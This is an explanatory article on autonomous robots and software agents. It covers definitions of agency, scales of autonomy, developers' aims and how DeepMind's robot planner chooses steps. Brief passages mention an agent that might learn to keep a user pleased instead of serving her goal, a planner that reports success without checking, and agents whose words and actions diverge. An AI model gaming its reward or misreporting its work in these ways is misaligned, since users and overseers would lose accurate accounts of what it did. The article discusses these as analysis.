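# Robots and digital agents built to make their own choices, and how people oversee them

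## What does it mean for a machine to make its own choices?

An autonomous machine is a robot or a piece of software that decides some of what it does without a person making those decisions. A driverless taxi chooses its lane and speed. A coding agent, which is a language model with access to a computer, reads a bug report, finds the faulty file and rewrites it. Neither follows a list of actions that a programmer wrote in advance, and no remote operator steers either one. Engineers have built simple autonomous machines for decades, and large neural networks now let one machine handle many tasks that its makers never specified.

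When engineers say that such a machine "chooses" or "decides", they mean that it had several options and that something inside it, rather than a person at that moment, determined which one it took. The words don't imply that the machine is conscious. Machines vary enormously in how much they choose in this sense, and a household chore can illustrate the range.

### Clearing a table in four ways

In scripted automation, a machine repeats steps that its programmers fixed in advance. A scripted robot arm clearing plates after a family dinner would go to stored coordinates, close its gripper, lift, swing to the dishwasher, open the gripper, and go to the next coordinates. This could work if the programmers knew exactly how the family would leave the table. Scripts work well in a factory where parts arrive in the same place every time, but if a child pushes her plate ten centimetres to the left,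 the gripper misses it and the arm swings to the dishwasher without it. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), which grades artificial agents by autonomy, puts a hard-coded task at level zero.

A teleoperated robot handles the moved plate easily because a person watches through its cameras and steers its arms from a distance. The operator makes the decisions, though the robot may look very clever to a guest in the kitchen.

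Now suppose the family tells a robot to "clear the table" and leaves the room. The robot has to work out from its camera images what is on the table, remove the glasses before pulling at the tablecloth, scrape each plate before stacking it, and find a way to grip each object. Many such robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements.

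The last robot gets no instructions. It rolls through the kitchen at nine in the evening, detects that everyone has stopped eating, and chooses to clear the table rather than do the laundry.

These machines differ in which choices people leave to them. Choosing movements means deciding how to move, including the angle of the wrist and the force of the grip. Choosing steps means deciding which actions to take, and in what order, to complete a task that somebody has set. Choosing goals means deciding which task to pursue. The scripted arm and the teleoperated robot make none of these choices, the instructed robot chooses movements and steps, and the self-starting robot chooses all three.

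A machine can also make one kind of choice without the others. If a person stands by the table calling out "now the blue cup, now the fork", the robot chooses only its movements. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, describes the opposite case, in which smart glasses watch a task and tell the wearer what to do next. The software chooses the steps and the wearer makes the movements. A kitchen controller could even choose only the goals, by looking at the room, selecting the next chore and starting the scripted arm, whose steps and movements are fixed.

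Whether an action is a goal or a step toward one depends on the instruction the machine was given. Chai and Railton imagine a household robot with the job of keeping the food supply replenished. It has to learn what the family eats, look behind things in the fridge, check dates on packets and order what is missing. If it buys milk on Tuesday, that is a step in its assigned job, even though nobody told it to buy milk. Similarly, clearing the table is a step for a robot whose owner once told it to keep the flat tidy, but a goal for a robot with no instructions. The statement that a machine "sets its own goals" therefore means little unless we know what standing instruction it had. Chai and Railton write that for most present AI agents, people supply the end goal and the system forms sub-goals and plans. They add that the idea of an agent does not require this, since animals revise their ends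 as well as their means; whether a machine can do so is a separate question.

### Whose agenda?

The usual technical term for such a machine is "agent", but the field has no agreed definition of it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes definitions from two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Both definitions concern how a system chooses its steps, but neither requires it to choose its own goals, and OpenAI's "on your behalf" nearly rules that out. The lack of a precise definition may cause practical problems. Lassiter and Bent cite research by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents did not understand when they had to take over.

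The argument over what counts as an autonomous agent is older than language models. In 1995 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab defined autonomous agents as computational systems that inhabit a complex, changing environment, sense it and act in it autonomously, and thereby "realize a set of goals or tasks for which they are designed". A year earlier, in *Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents*, Maes (1994) had used a phrase closer to the study of animals, "time-dependent goals or motivations". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected about a dozen such definitions and proposed their own, in which an autonomous agent is a system within an environment that senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later.

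Franklin and Graesser use the disputed phrase "its own agenda" in a much weaker sense than it suggests. The agent need not have chosen its purposes, which can be drives that evolved, as in animals, or goals that someone else designed in, as in software. They say that even a thermostat qualifies, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes." A thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the heating on and off for months, which changes the temperature it senses next. Its agenda is to keep the room at the temperature the householder set, such as twenty degrees.

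A payroll program fails Franklin and Graesser's test because its output does not normally affect its later input, and it stops after each run until someone calls it again. Their definition therefore depends mainly on feedback and persistence, and very little on the word "own". They even list "flexible", meaning that the actions are not scripted, as optional. A machine whose makers fixed every response in advance can be an autonomous agent in their sense, though it would score zero in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*.

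Other definitions require even less. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their standard AI textbook, counted as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors. Franklin and Graesser object that if input counts as sensing and output as acting, every program is an agent. Maes's definition is a little stricter because it requires a complex, dynamic environment, but whether a thermostat qualifies then depends on whether a living room is complex. A workable definition of "agent" is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them over time towards some goal, whoever set that goal. Any claim that the system chose the goal itself then needs separate evidence in each case.

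Russell and Norvig also proposed a different test of autonomy. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports their view that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts and learning. By this test, a thermostat has little autonomy. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, has a great deal; Chai and Railton cite its developers' argument that its play improved as they took human input away. But people chose the games AlphaZero played, so a machine can rely very little on its designers' knowledge and still have no say in its purpose.

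### What a body adds

A digital agent acts through computers and networks, for example by editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. An embodied agent senses and acts through a body. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes the new robots as combining features of two older kinds of machine. Classical industrial robots have bodies but little capacity to reason about what they are doing, while most software agents have that capacity but no body.

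The most obvious consequence is that robots can cause physical harm, even without ill intent. Perlo and colleagues write that robots can "hit, cut, bump, maim, attack, and more". One of their examples is a humanoid robot that doesn't understand why it shouldn't put a full glass of milk on a tilted table. A chatbot with the same gap in understanding would give someone bad advice, which that person could ignore.

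Physical acts are also hard to undo. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) sorts environments by this property, among others. A simulated environment can often be reset. In what the paper calls a mediated environment, the system affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, changes persist and may be irreversible. The difference between physical acts and software is one of degree. A programmer can usually restore yesterday's version of a file, which isn't possible with a broken wine glass, but a software agent can also wire money or email a confidential file with no person in between, and may be unable to undo it.

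How much a machine must decide for itself also depends on how quickly it has to act. A coding agent that is unsure about a line can wait until morning for an answer, but a robot's surroundings keep changing while it waits. Chai and Railton point out that a driverless car must make split-second decisions to avoid an accident, with no time to consult a human controller. An early definition by José Brustoloni, which Franklin and Graesser quote, requires any agent to respond in good time to events that it did not schedule. For fast physical work, the machine therefore has to choose its own movements unless a person steers throughout. People can still choose the goals, and often the steps.

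Much of the research literature also counts agents in virtual worlds as embodied, and Lassiter and Bent describe two test tasks that show why. In visual question answering, a system receives a fixed image and a question about it. In embodied question answering, a person might ask "In what room is the blue couch?", and the agent has to move through the house, looking through a first-person camera, until it finds the couch. Even if the house exists only in a computer, the agent has a location, sees only what is visible from there, and changes what it sees by moving. These features distinguish a robot's problem from a chatbot's. Developers value virtual bodies because they avoid the dangers of physical ones. Chai and Railton describe photorealistic simulators in which agents learn by trial and error without breaking anything, although transferring the skill to a real room remains difficult.

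The meaning of "embodied AI" is not settled either. Perlo and colleagues define it as AI grounded in the physical world, which would leave out virtual figures. They concede that the term is partly a marketing device to set new products apart from traditional robotics.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have tried for half a century to build a scale for how much choice a machine has. The best known attempt is Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people and computers might share control of remote manipulators and sensors, and distinguished ten levels.

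At level 1 the person does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer lists options, at level 3 it also recommends one, and at level 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At level 5 the computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves. At level 6 it announces the action early enough for the person to stop it. From level 7 the computer does the whole job. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it judges that the person should be told. At level 10 the computer also decides whether to do the job at all.

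At level 5 of this scale, the table-clearing robot throws out leftover rice only if someone approves. At level 6, it says it will throw the rice out in one minute unless someone objects. At level 7, it throws the rice out and then tells the family.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) links this scale, through later work on human factors and the car industry's levels of driving automation, to a recent scale for software agents, which it adopts. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) set out that recent scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as how far designers intend an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each of their five levels after the user's role. To show that the level is a design decision, they run one request through all five levels with the same model, tools and computer. In the request, a user wants help working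 out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

When the user is an operator, she plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she asks. As a collaborator, she edits a plan the agent has drafted, leaves the reading to the agent, does the data analysis herself, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. As a consultant, she gives her preferences and expertise when the agent, which now leads the work, asks for them. She can pause it or ask for changes, but she can no longer take over its part. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs her approval, for instance when it meets a login screen or is about to take a consequential step. As an observer, she can read the activity log, but her only control is an emergency off-switch. Engineers would say that the approver is in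 the loop for the actions she must approve, and that the observer is on the loop because she watches and can intervene.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Software that can only call a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody checking has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An assistant that has a browser and a code editor but asks before acting has more agency and less autonomy. Their main point is that a more capable model does not have to be more autonomous, and this comparison supports it well. To measure autonomy, they propose that evaluators let an agent try a set of tasks alone, then add user involvement round by round until it passes some threshold. The agent's level would depend on how much help it needed. But a weak agent needs help too, not only a deferential one, so the result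 would mix what the designers permit with what the agent can do.

Neither scale separates the three kinds of choice. Sheridan and Verplank's scale includes the choice of goals only at level 10, together with the power to withhold what happened. Feng and colleagues' scale does not include it, because they define the user as whoever issues the initial request. The robot that notices the dirty table by itself has no user in that sense, and even an agent whose user is only an observer is working on something a user or another agent asked for.

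One response is to describe agency along several dimensions instead of a single scale. Chai and Railton treat it as a profile of seven capacities, including representation, planning and learning. One of the seven is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction. Efficacy is how much the system can change its environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity is how far the system can break a goal into parts and balance them. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle. They rated four well-known systems, all now old: AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that could operate a computer; and a Waymo driverless car.

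| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both have an autonomy score of 3, and somebody who knew only that number might supervise them in the same way. But AlphaGo can only place stones on a Go board, while Claude could send instructions to outside computer systems. They also received the score for different reasons. AlphaGo plays whole games unaided but needs people to start and end them, while Claude carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision. The ratings are the judgement of two researchers, who call their efficacy scale a heuristic. Other researchers might score the systems slightly differently, but the difference between a board game and a computer with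 network access would remain.

The table also doesn't show which choices a system makes. AlphaGo chose every move but not whether to play. The Waymo car chooses its steering and route, while the passenger chooses the destination. In this scheme, the ability to generate its own goals belongs to the top level of goal complexity rather than to autonomy, so a system could in principle be fully autonomous while pursuing only goals set by others.

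### The philosopher's sense

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for self and law, and philosophers have mostly kept to that older meaning. An autonomous person, in this sense, governs herself by reasons she endorses, which takes more than being left alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention a family of theories, associated with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that explains self-government by distinguishing a person's desires from her higher-level attitudes toward them. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask why she eats when she is under stress, conclude that anxiety ought not to drive her eating, and adopt a policy for dinner. Frankfurt's best-known case is an addict who wants the drug and also wants to be rid of that desire. Nobody forces him to take the drug, but he acts on a desire he rejects.

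An agent can be autonomous by the engineer's measure but not by the philosopher's, or the reverse. The robot that clears the table unasked, reports to nobody and ignores objections would rank at the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. To be autonomous in Frankfurt's sense, it would have to examine its tendency to tidy, consider whether there was good reason for it, and keep or drop it accordingly. A trainee surgeon who makes only the cuts that a senior colleague dictates would rank at the bottom of that scale, yet she governs herself as much as anyone does.

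Could a machine meet the stricter standard? A language model can already criticise its own plan and write a better one, which resembles reflection from the outside. Chai and Railton list self-reflection and self-regulation in light of norms among the marks of more sophisticated agency. They think neural networks could in principle model themselves well enough to assess which of their internal processes lead to harm, while remaining well short of full self-consciousness. The fact that a machine's standards for such an assessment come from training doesn't by itself show that it endorses nothing, because human standards come from upbringing, and philosophers have not agreed on which ways of acquiring a value leave it one's own. A better reason for doubt is that nobody knows how to tell from a system's behaviour whether it endorses its standards or only imitates endorsement fluently.

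Engineers do not have to wait for philosophers to answer this question. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel state that their account does not require humanlike mental states, and Feng and colleagues use "intention" to mean any impetus for action. An official deciding how closely people should watch a kitchen robot can use the engineer's measure alone. People need the philosopher's measure if they want to blame the robot for breaking a plate, or if they think that switching it off would violate its right to govern itself.

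## Which developers want such machines, and why?

Google DeepMind and Figure, two prominent developers of general-purpose robots, want machines that choose their own movements and steps, but expect people to keep choosing the goals. The developers who want machines with goals of their own mostly make software characters for games or companionship. Nearly all of these developers have something to sell, so their statements are better evidence of their aims than of what they have built.

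### Robots that take instructions

Google DeepMind supplies AI models for robots that other companies build. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, called the July release a milestone towards "solving AGI in the physical world". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can. In the company's more modest demonstration, a person chose the goal and the robot chose its footsteps and grip. Asked to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf", a humanoid called Apollo 2 walked to a table, picked up the can, carried it a few steps to the shelves and put it in its place.

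For longer jobs, DeepMind adds an embodied reasoning model, which plans a robot's steps, calls a vision-language-action model to carry them out and checks the result. Parada writes that it can manage tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. The decisions all serve a user's instruction, and DeepMind tests whether the model asks for human help when it is unsure. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) advertised a newer model for its dexterity, reliability and safety.

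Figure, a Californian company, builds complete humanoid robots. Its *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* describes a robot with two legs and two hands that can work wherever people do, first in warehouses and factories and later in homes. The company wants the robot to "perform everyday tasks autonomously", but the roadmap contains nothing about robots deciding which tasks are worth doing. When Figure writes that humans "could leave the loop altogether", it is referring to robots building other robots, which it expects to bring prices down.

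Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, spoke more grandly at a Salesforce conference in 2025, saying "We're building a new species", according to OODA Loop's *We're building a new species, not robots*. Adcock was explaining a plan to replace human labour, and although a species has ends of its own, the remark is a sales claim about the same machine the roadmap describes. The Free Press Journal's *We will see billions of humanoids on the planet in our lifetime* reports an interview in which Adcock predicted that humanoids would end up doing most physical work. The prediction leaves open who will assign that work.

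Adcock's most specific target was for Figure to put a robot in a home it had never seen, in 2026, and have it do useful work for days with very little human help. The target comes from Metatrends' *Figure's General Purpose Robot* (2026), a newsletter by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. Diamandis is not a neutral source, because Adcock has taught at the summit that Diamandis runs, and the newsletter sells seats for it. Both men use "autonomous" to mean that no human is in the loop, and in particular that no remote operator is steering the robot. Under a standing instruction to keep the house clean, the robot would decide whether to start with the laundry or the dishes, which is about as close as Figure's plans come to a choice of goals.

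The Norwegian-American company 1X has put a humanoid home robot, NEO, on the market before it can work alone. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gave its price as $20,000, or $499 a month, and reported that operators would steer it at first. *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (Компьютерра, 2026) reported that NEO was on sale by October and that an operator in a virtual-reality headset was still controlling it. NEO's hands sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Autonomy here means that NEO itself would choose the movements and steps for a customer's task, as the operator does now.

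### Why not use a script or an operator?

The most common reason for building such robots is that scripts fail when surroundings vary. Parada complains that most robots are pre-programmed or teleoperated for narrow, repetitive sequences and can't adapt to unpredictable places. Diamandis reports that Figure's engineers once controlled its robots with several hundred thousand lines of handwritten code, and for each new behaviour they had to anticipate more special cases, then write and debug more code. They later replaced 109,000 lines with a neural network that learns from examples. (Diamandis says this was all of the code, which doesn't fit the earlier figure.) A script also suits only one body, whereas DeepMind says it can adapt its on-device model to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples.

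This is a good reason, but people can also build the environment to suit the machine, as Figure itself mentions. A dishwasher washes plates well without recognising them, because it is a closed box and people load the racks. Figure expects its own first jobs to be "structured and repetitive", and scripts do best at those jobs. The case for learned behaviour is therefore strongest in places that nobody wants to rearrange, such as a family kitchen. Even there, it supports only letting the machine choose its movements and steps. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the machine has more trouble working out how to clear the table, but the owner can still tell it just as easily that she wants the table cleared.

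An operator can cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, but operators cost money. If 1X paid one $15 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would cover about 33 hours, or just over an hour a day, leaving nothing for the robot itself. 1X could hire in countries with lower wages or have one person look after several robots, but the second option works only if each robot manages alone most of the time. Mielnik also notes doubts about privacy when operators steer a robot around somebody's home. A robot that chose its own movements and steps would remove most of the need for an operator, and the customer could still tell it what to do.

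Figure argues more broadly that growth will require more automation, citing more than 10 million unsafe or undesirable jobs in the United States and an ageing population. It gives no source for the number, and such jobs are not necessarily vacant. Diamandis pitches household robots leased for about $300 a month, or forty cents an hour, but that hourly rate assumes that the robot works day and night. If it does two hours of chores a day, the lease comes to $5 an hour, which is still cheap if nobody has to come and help it. However strong the economic case is, it supports robots that do the work people assign, such as packing in a short-staffed warehouse, rather than robots that choose their own work.

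Network delay is a narrower reason. Parada writes that many robots have to work without network latency (the time a signal takes to travel to a distant computer and back) or without any connection at all, and DeepMind offers a smaller model that runs on the robot itself. A glass that slips from a gripper at table height hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so a correction that arrives half a second later is useless. The robot therefore needs to control its grip locally, but the delay doesn't require it to plan locally too, since a decision to clear the glasses before the plates can wait a second for an answer from a data centre. A person can still choose the task, such as clearing the table, before the robot starts.

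### Characters that act unasked

People who build AI companions have a different reason. They think a machine that always waits for instructions is poor company. Personhood, a small company whose app still has a waiting list, promises "AI people" who "make their own choices, have boundaries, and sometimes say no". These AI people are supposed to remember conversations from months ago, have moods and show initiative. The company says, "We're not building tools. We're building people." Its stated reason is loneliness, and it says that 80% of Generation Z report feeling lonely, without giving a source.

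In *This Founder Is Bringing AI Life Simulation To Market*, Stone describes LifeSim, a simulated world for players in which characters form goals, friendships and grudges while the player is away. The software simulates the part the player sees in detail and uses less computation for everything else, so that the world can keep changing overnight. The article is promotional, and its publisher states that its newsroom had no part in it. It cites a peak session of seven hours as a sign that people are forming bonds with the characters. But that is the longest session anybody had, and it is almost no evidence about the ordinary user, who may have left after ten minutes.

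Companionship seems to require some initiative. It is hard to think of someone as a friend if they never call first and have no plans of their own. But much simpler software can provide some of the experience. If a user mentions a job interview on Thursday, a program can store the date and send "How did it go?" at six that evening. The user may be touched, although the program made no choice. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit a companion's freedom, since one that chose its own goals might lose interest in a paying customer. Personhood promises AI people who can choose how they interact, which is less freedom than choosing whether to interact. Companionship may be a reason to let software choose when to speak and what to talk about, within limits that the company sets. Neither company's publicity includes evidence that users become less lonely.

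Fundamental Research Labs, formerly called Altera, has the most ambitious aims. Its founder, the neuroscientist Robert Yang, told Mitchell (2025), in *'Digital humans' in a virtual world*, that the company wants to build literal "digital humans" with general intelligence, emotion, desire and consciousness. Yang didn't claim that the existing agents were conscious. Built In Austin's company profile, *Fundamental Research Labs*, describes machines that can "learn, care, and grow alongside us", and a move from games such as Minecraft to the user's own computer. The word "care" is marketing here, since the profile gives no evidence that the agents care about anyone.

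Yang explained one way the company gets an agent to act without a request. A number in the program rises over time and falls whenever something happens that a language model rates as interesting. When the number passes a threshold, the agent's central module receives the message that it feels bored, and the agent looks for something to do. The agent chooses the new activity, but the developers decided that it should get bored and how quickly. In Project Sid, the company's simulated Minecraft society, they also gave some agents roles, such as mayor.

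Yang's reason for wanting machines with desires is that people will find it hard to work with very powerful machines that lack basic human qualities. Yang also argues that emotions help people trust each other. Crying is hard to fake, and we are better at spotting a false smile than at producing one, so expressions show other people what we really want. An AI that expressed emotion in the same way would let us see its motives.

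The weak point in this argument is that human expressions are informative because we can't fully control them, whereas engineers control what a digital agent displays. In Yang's experience, players found it extremely frustrating when an agent agreed to do something and then didn't do it. This could happen because one module chose the words and another chose the action. The company fixed it by having the agent form an intention first and sending that intention to both modules. So an agent's expressions are linked to what it is going to do only if somebody builds that link. When Mitchell asked whether agents would be unhappy about being taken away, Yang replied that developers could more easily control that, and could make them "be okay with it". A company with that much control could also give its agents a reassuring smile that had nothing to do with their plans. People who work with a powerful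 machine need to know what it is trying to do, but an accurate report of its intentions would meet that need, and the machine wouldn't have to desire anything.

Yang also has a scientific reason. Neuroscientists tend to study working memory or decision-making separately, but Yang thinks that understanding a mind requires building one with all its major functions. Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. His motive is similar. "We're trying to figure out the mind," he says in *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. He adds that having a goal is a central part of the mind.

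Of all these reasons, this one most clearly supports building machines that choose their own goals, because researchers who want to explain how animals come to want things can learn from an artificial creature that also comes to want things. How much they learn depends on how they build it. Many of Yang's modules are language models assigned to tasks such as planning or guessing what others think, and these models were trained on a great deal of human writing about how people behave. If such an agent behaves like a bored person, it may be imitating boredom without sharing the mechanism behind it, and Yang accepts that the brain probably doesn't use a language model to decide what is interesting. The research also needs no customers, so scientists could do it in a sealed Minecraft world without giving the agent access to anyone's email.

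### The Era of Experience

Sutton's best-known case for more independent agents is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay he wrote with David Silver, who worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems. They argue that AI has learned too much from people and too little from its own actions. Language models learn from human text, and they think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the text that could improve a strong model. Human text also doesn't contain theorems that nobody has discovered. An agent that acts and observes the results produces new data, and the data improve as the agent does.

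Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written. It then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways. The agents will learn over months or years, whereas chatbots typically carried little from one conversation to the next. They will act through sensors, computers and laboratory equipment as well as conversation. Their rewards will come from the effects of their actions. They will also plan by predicting those effects, perhaps using reasoning that doesn't resemble human language.

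The third change matters most to who chooses. Developers often train language models on judgements people make of an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton compare this to an expert rating a cake recipe by reading it. They would prefer to bake the cake and ask whoever eats it whether it was good. They call the eater's verdict a grounded reward because it measures a consequence in the world.

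The user still names the goal, such as "improve my fitness". A neural network turns signals such as her heart rate, sleep and step count into a single number, and the agent spends months learning which suggestions raise it. Meanwhile, she reports how satisfied she is, and a second, slower process adjusts the network so that the number better reflects what she wants. If she complains that she is exhausted, the network could start to give sleep more weight. Silver and Sutton describe this as optimising on two levels, with the user's feedback at the top and the measured signals below.

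The user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the steps, but in this scheme a learned network determines what counts as fitness. If the network gives most weight to step counts, a woman who wants to lift heavier weights will get a lot of advice about walking. Her feedback can correct that if she notices the problem and the agent hasn't simply learned to keep her pleased.

The main question is whether everyday signals can guide such an agent as reliably as a proof checker guided AlphaProof. A formal proof either passes or fails, but a student's Spanish exam results, which the essay suggests as a reward, can rise through drilling while she still can't order a meal in Spanish. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered closed problems with precise rewards but not open-ended ones. They think combining richer signals with adjustable rewards will change this, but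 the essay only sketches a method and reports no experiment with the fitness agent or anything like it.

They acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals over long periods give people "fewer opportunities" to intervene, and that agents that don't reason in human terms may be harder to interpret. They also see advantages for safety, though they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is upsetting people and change its behaviour. People could also correct a badly chosen reward before it did great damage, provided someone spotted the mistake early. Learning from physical experiments takes time, which may slow down an AI that is improving itself.

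Both men now run companies based on these ideas. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn points out that whoever trains a model this way sets the reward, so even an extraordinarily capable agent would begin with a purpose that someone else chose. Sutton left another start-up in July to found Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lab's target as an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far too complex for any agent or simulator to capture, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. That seems right for a household robot, which will meet new objects,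 guests and furniture long after it leaves the factory. But this is a reason to let the robot keep learning how to do its job, which it can do while its owner still decides what the job is.

### Keeping the user in charge

Personhood lists "Tools that serve you" among the failings of present AI. Imbue, founded in San Francisco in 2021, does want such tools, but doubts that people have them. According to its *We build tools that put software under your control*, today's agents work for the companies that built them. Imbue wants an open system in which users can "understand, modify, and verify" their agents, and a future in which "humans remain at the helm".

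Imbue accepts agents that act without step-by-step instructions, but it questions whose goals they serve. That question is awkward for anyone who sells a character with a will of its own. When an AI companion declines to discuss something, the user can't tell whether the refusal comes from what its makers call its personality or from a setting that protects the company. Imbue proposes to let users inspect their agents and change what they find. This is also a promise on a company's website, and verification is the hardest part to deliver. A user can read the instructions a developer gave an agent, but if a large neural network makes the decisions, those instructions won't fully explain why it acted as it did.

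## How does a robot decide what to do next?

In many new general-purpose robots, one neural network chooses the steps and a faster one chooses the movements. DeepMind's slower network is an embodied reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2. Its faster one is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which was Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, and DeepMind now calls version 2.5 its most advanced. The slower network sends the faster one instructions in plain English, so people can fairly easily follow what each contributes.

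### One instruction, step by step

Parada presents the Apollo 2 humanoid putting a watering can into a green bin as a demonstration of the VLA, which can follow such a short instruction directly. For longer jobs, DeepMind uses ER 2 to direct the work, and the same instruction illustrates how the two systems would divide it.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists text, images, video and audio as the model's inputs and only text as its output, so the model can't move anything by itself. To act, it writes the name of a tool from a list that developers provide in advance, and ordinary software runs that tool. One tool might drive the robot to a named place, and another might pass a sentence to the vision-language-action model (VLA).

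In Google's developer guide *Robotics with streaming*, a small program sends the model, ER 2, the latest camera frame and a fixed written prompt about once a second while the robot works. The prompt tells the model to call a tool named "ack" (short for "acknowledge") if the current step is going well, or "run_instruction" with the next step if the current one is complete. If the whole goal has been achieved, the model should call "reset" and tell the user.

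To move the watering can, ER 2 might first send the VLA "walk to the table", then answer "ack" for several seconds while Apollo walks. When a frame shows the robot at the table, ER 2 sends "pick up the watering can", and later "put it in the green bin". If the can slips and rolls away, a later frame shows an empty hand, and ER 2 can send the pick-up instruction again. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model can retry a failed step without restarting the whole job. When the can is in the bin, ER 2 calls "reset".

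Video alone doesn't trigger a response from the model, so a timer sends it a prompt every second. This is why the robot appears to watch its own work. Under the same prompt, the model waits for user input if no task is active, so Apollo wouldn't go on to water the plants. A developer could rewrite that instruction to make the model look for work, and the robot would then choose its goals as well as its steps.

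A simpler example shows why the pictures matter. In Google's *Task orchestration*, ER 2 receives one photograph and has to put a blue block into an orange bowl, using one command that moves an arm and another that opens or closes its gripper. It produces nine commands in a sensible order: open the gripper, move above the block, go down, close, rise, move above the bowl, go down, open, rise. It then reports that the task is complete. But the robot is a stand-in that returns "success" for every command, and the model gets no second photograph, so it would have reported the same thing if a real arm had missed the block.

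Even with video, robots have trouble judging when a step is finished. Hansen and Xu call this one of the hardest challenges in robotics. In their tests, ER 2 located key moments in a video to within about a second on average. That is accurate enough for putting a watering can on a shelf, but pouring coffee for a second too long can overfill the cup.

In *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) also measured how much depends on the planner by running an earlier VLA on long tasks with two different planners. Planning failures fell from 25.5% with an ordinary Gemini model to 9% with a model trained for embodied reasoning. Because the planner is separate from the system that controls movement, Hansen and Xu could also test ER 2 with a person steering the robot in place of the VLA.

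The VLA can choose some small steps too. In an example from the Gemini Robotics Team, someone says "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", and the planner looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast and decides to pack a rain jacket. The VLA divides the packing into segments of a few seconds, such as taking the jacket out of the wardrobe, and may divide these further into "move the gripper to the left" or "close the gripper". It can write these steps out before it moves. In one run, a water bottle slipped from Apollo's right hand and landed near its left. Without instructions from a planner, the VLA then wrote that it would pick the bottle up with the left hand.

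### What the VLA computes

Once the VLA has the instruction "pick up the watering can", it has to turn the words into motion. It does so with a policy, the learned rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does next. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write the policy as a probability distribution:

$$\pi(A_t \mid I_t, \ell_t, q_t)$$

The robot's policy, written $\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$, gives the probability of a series of movements $A_t$ given an observation $o_t$. The observation consists of the camera images $I_t$, the instruction $\ell_t$ and the positions of the robot's joints $q_t$. Engineers call the series of movements an action chunk, and each movement is usually a list of numbers, such as a target angle for every joint. If the robot learned from human operators, the probability is roughly the chance that a skilled operator would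 have moved that way in the same situation.

Engineers use a distribution because there is often more than one good way to move. Suppose a vase stands between the robot's hand and the watering can, and half the operators who demonstrated the task went left around it and half went right. A network that learned only the average of their movements would reach straight into the vase. A distribution can give high probability to both routes and almost none to the path between them.

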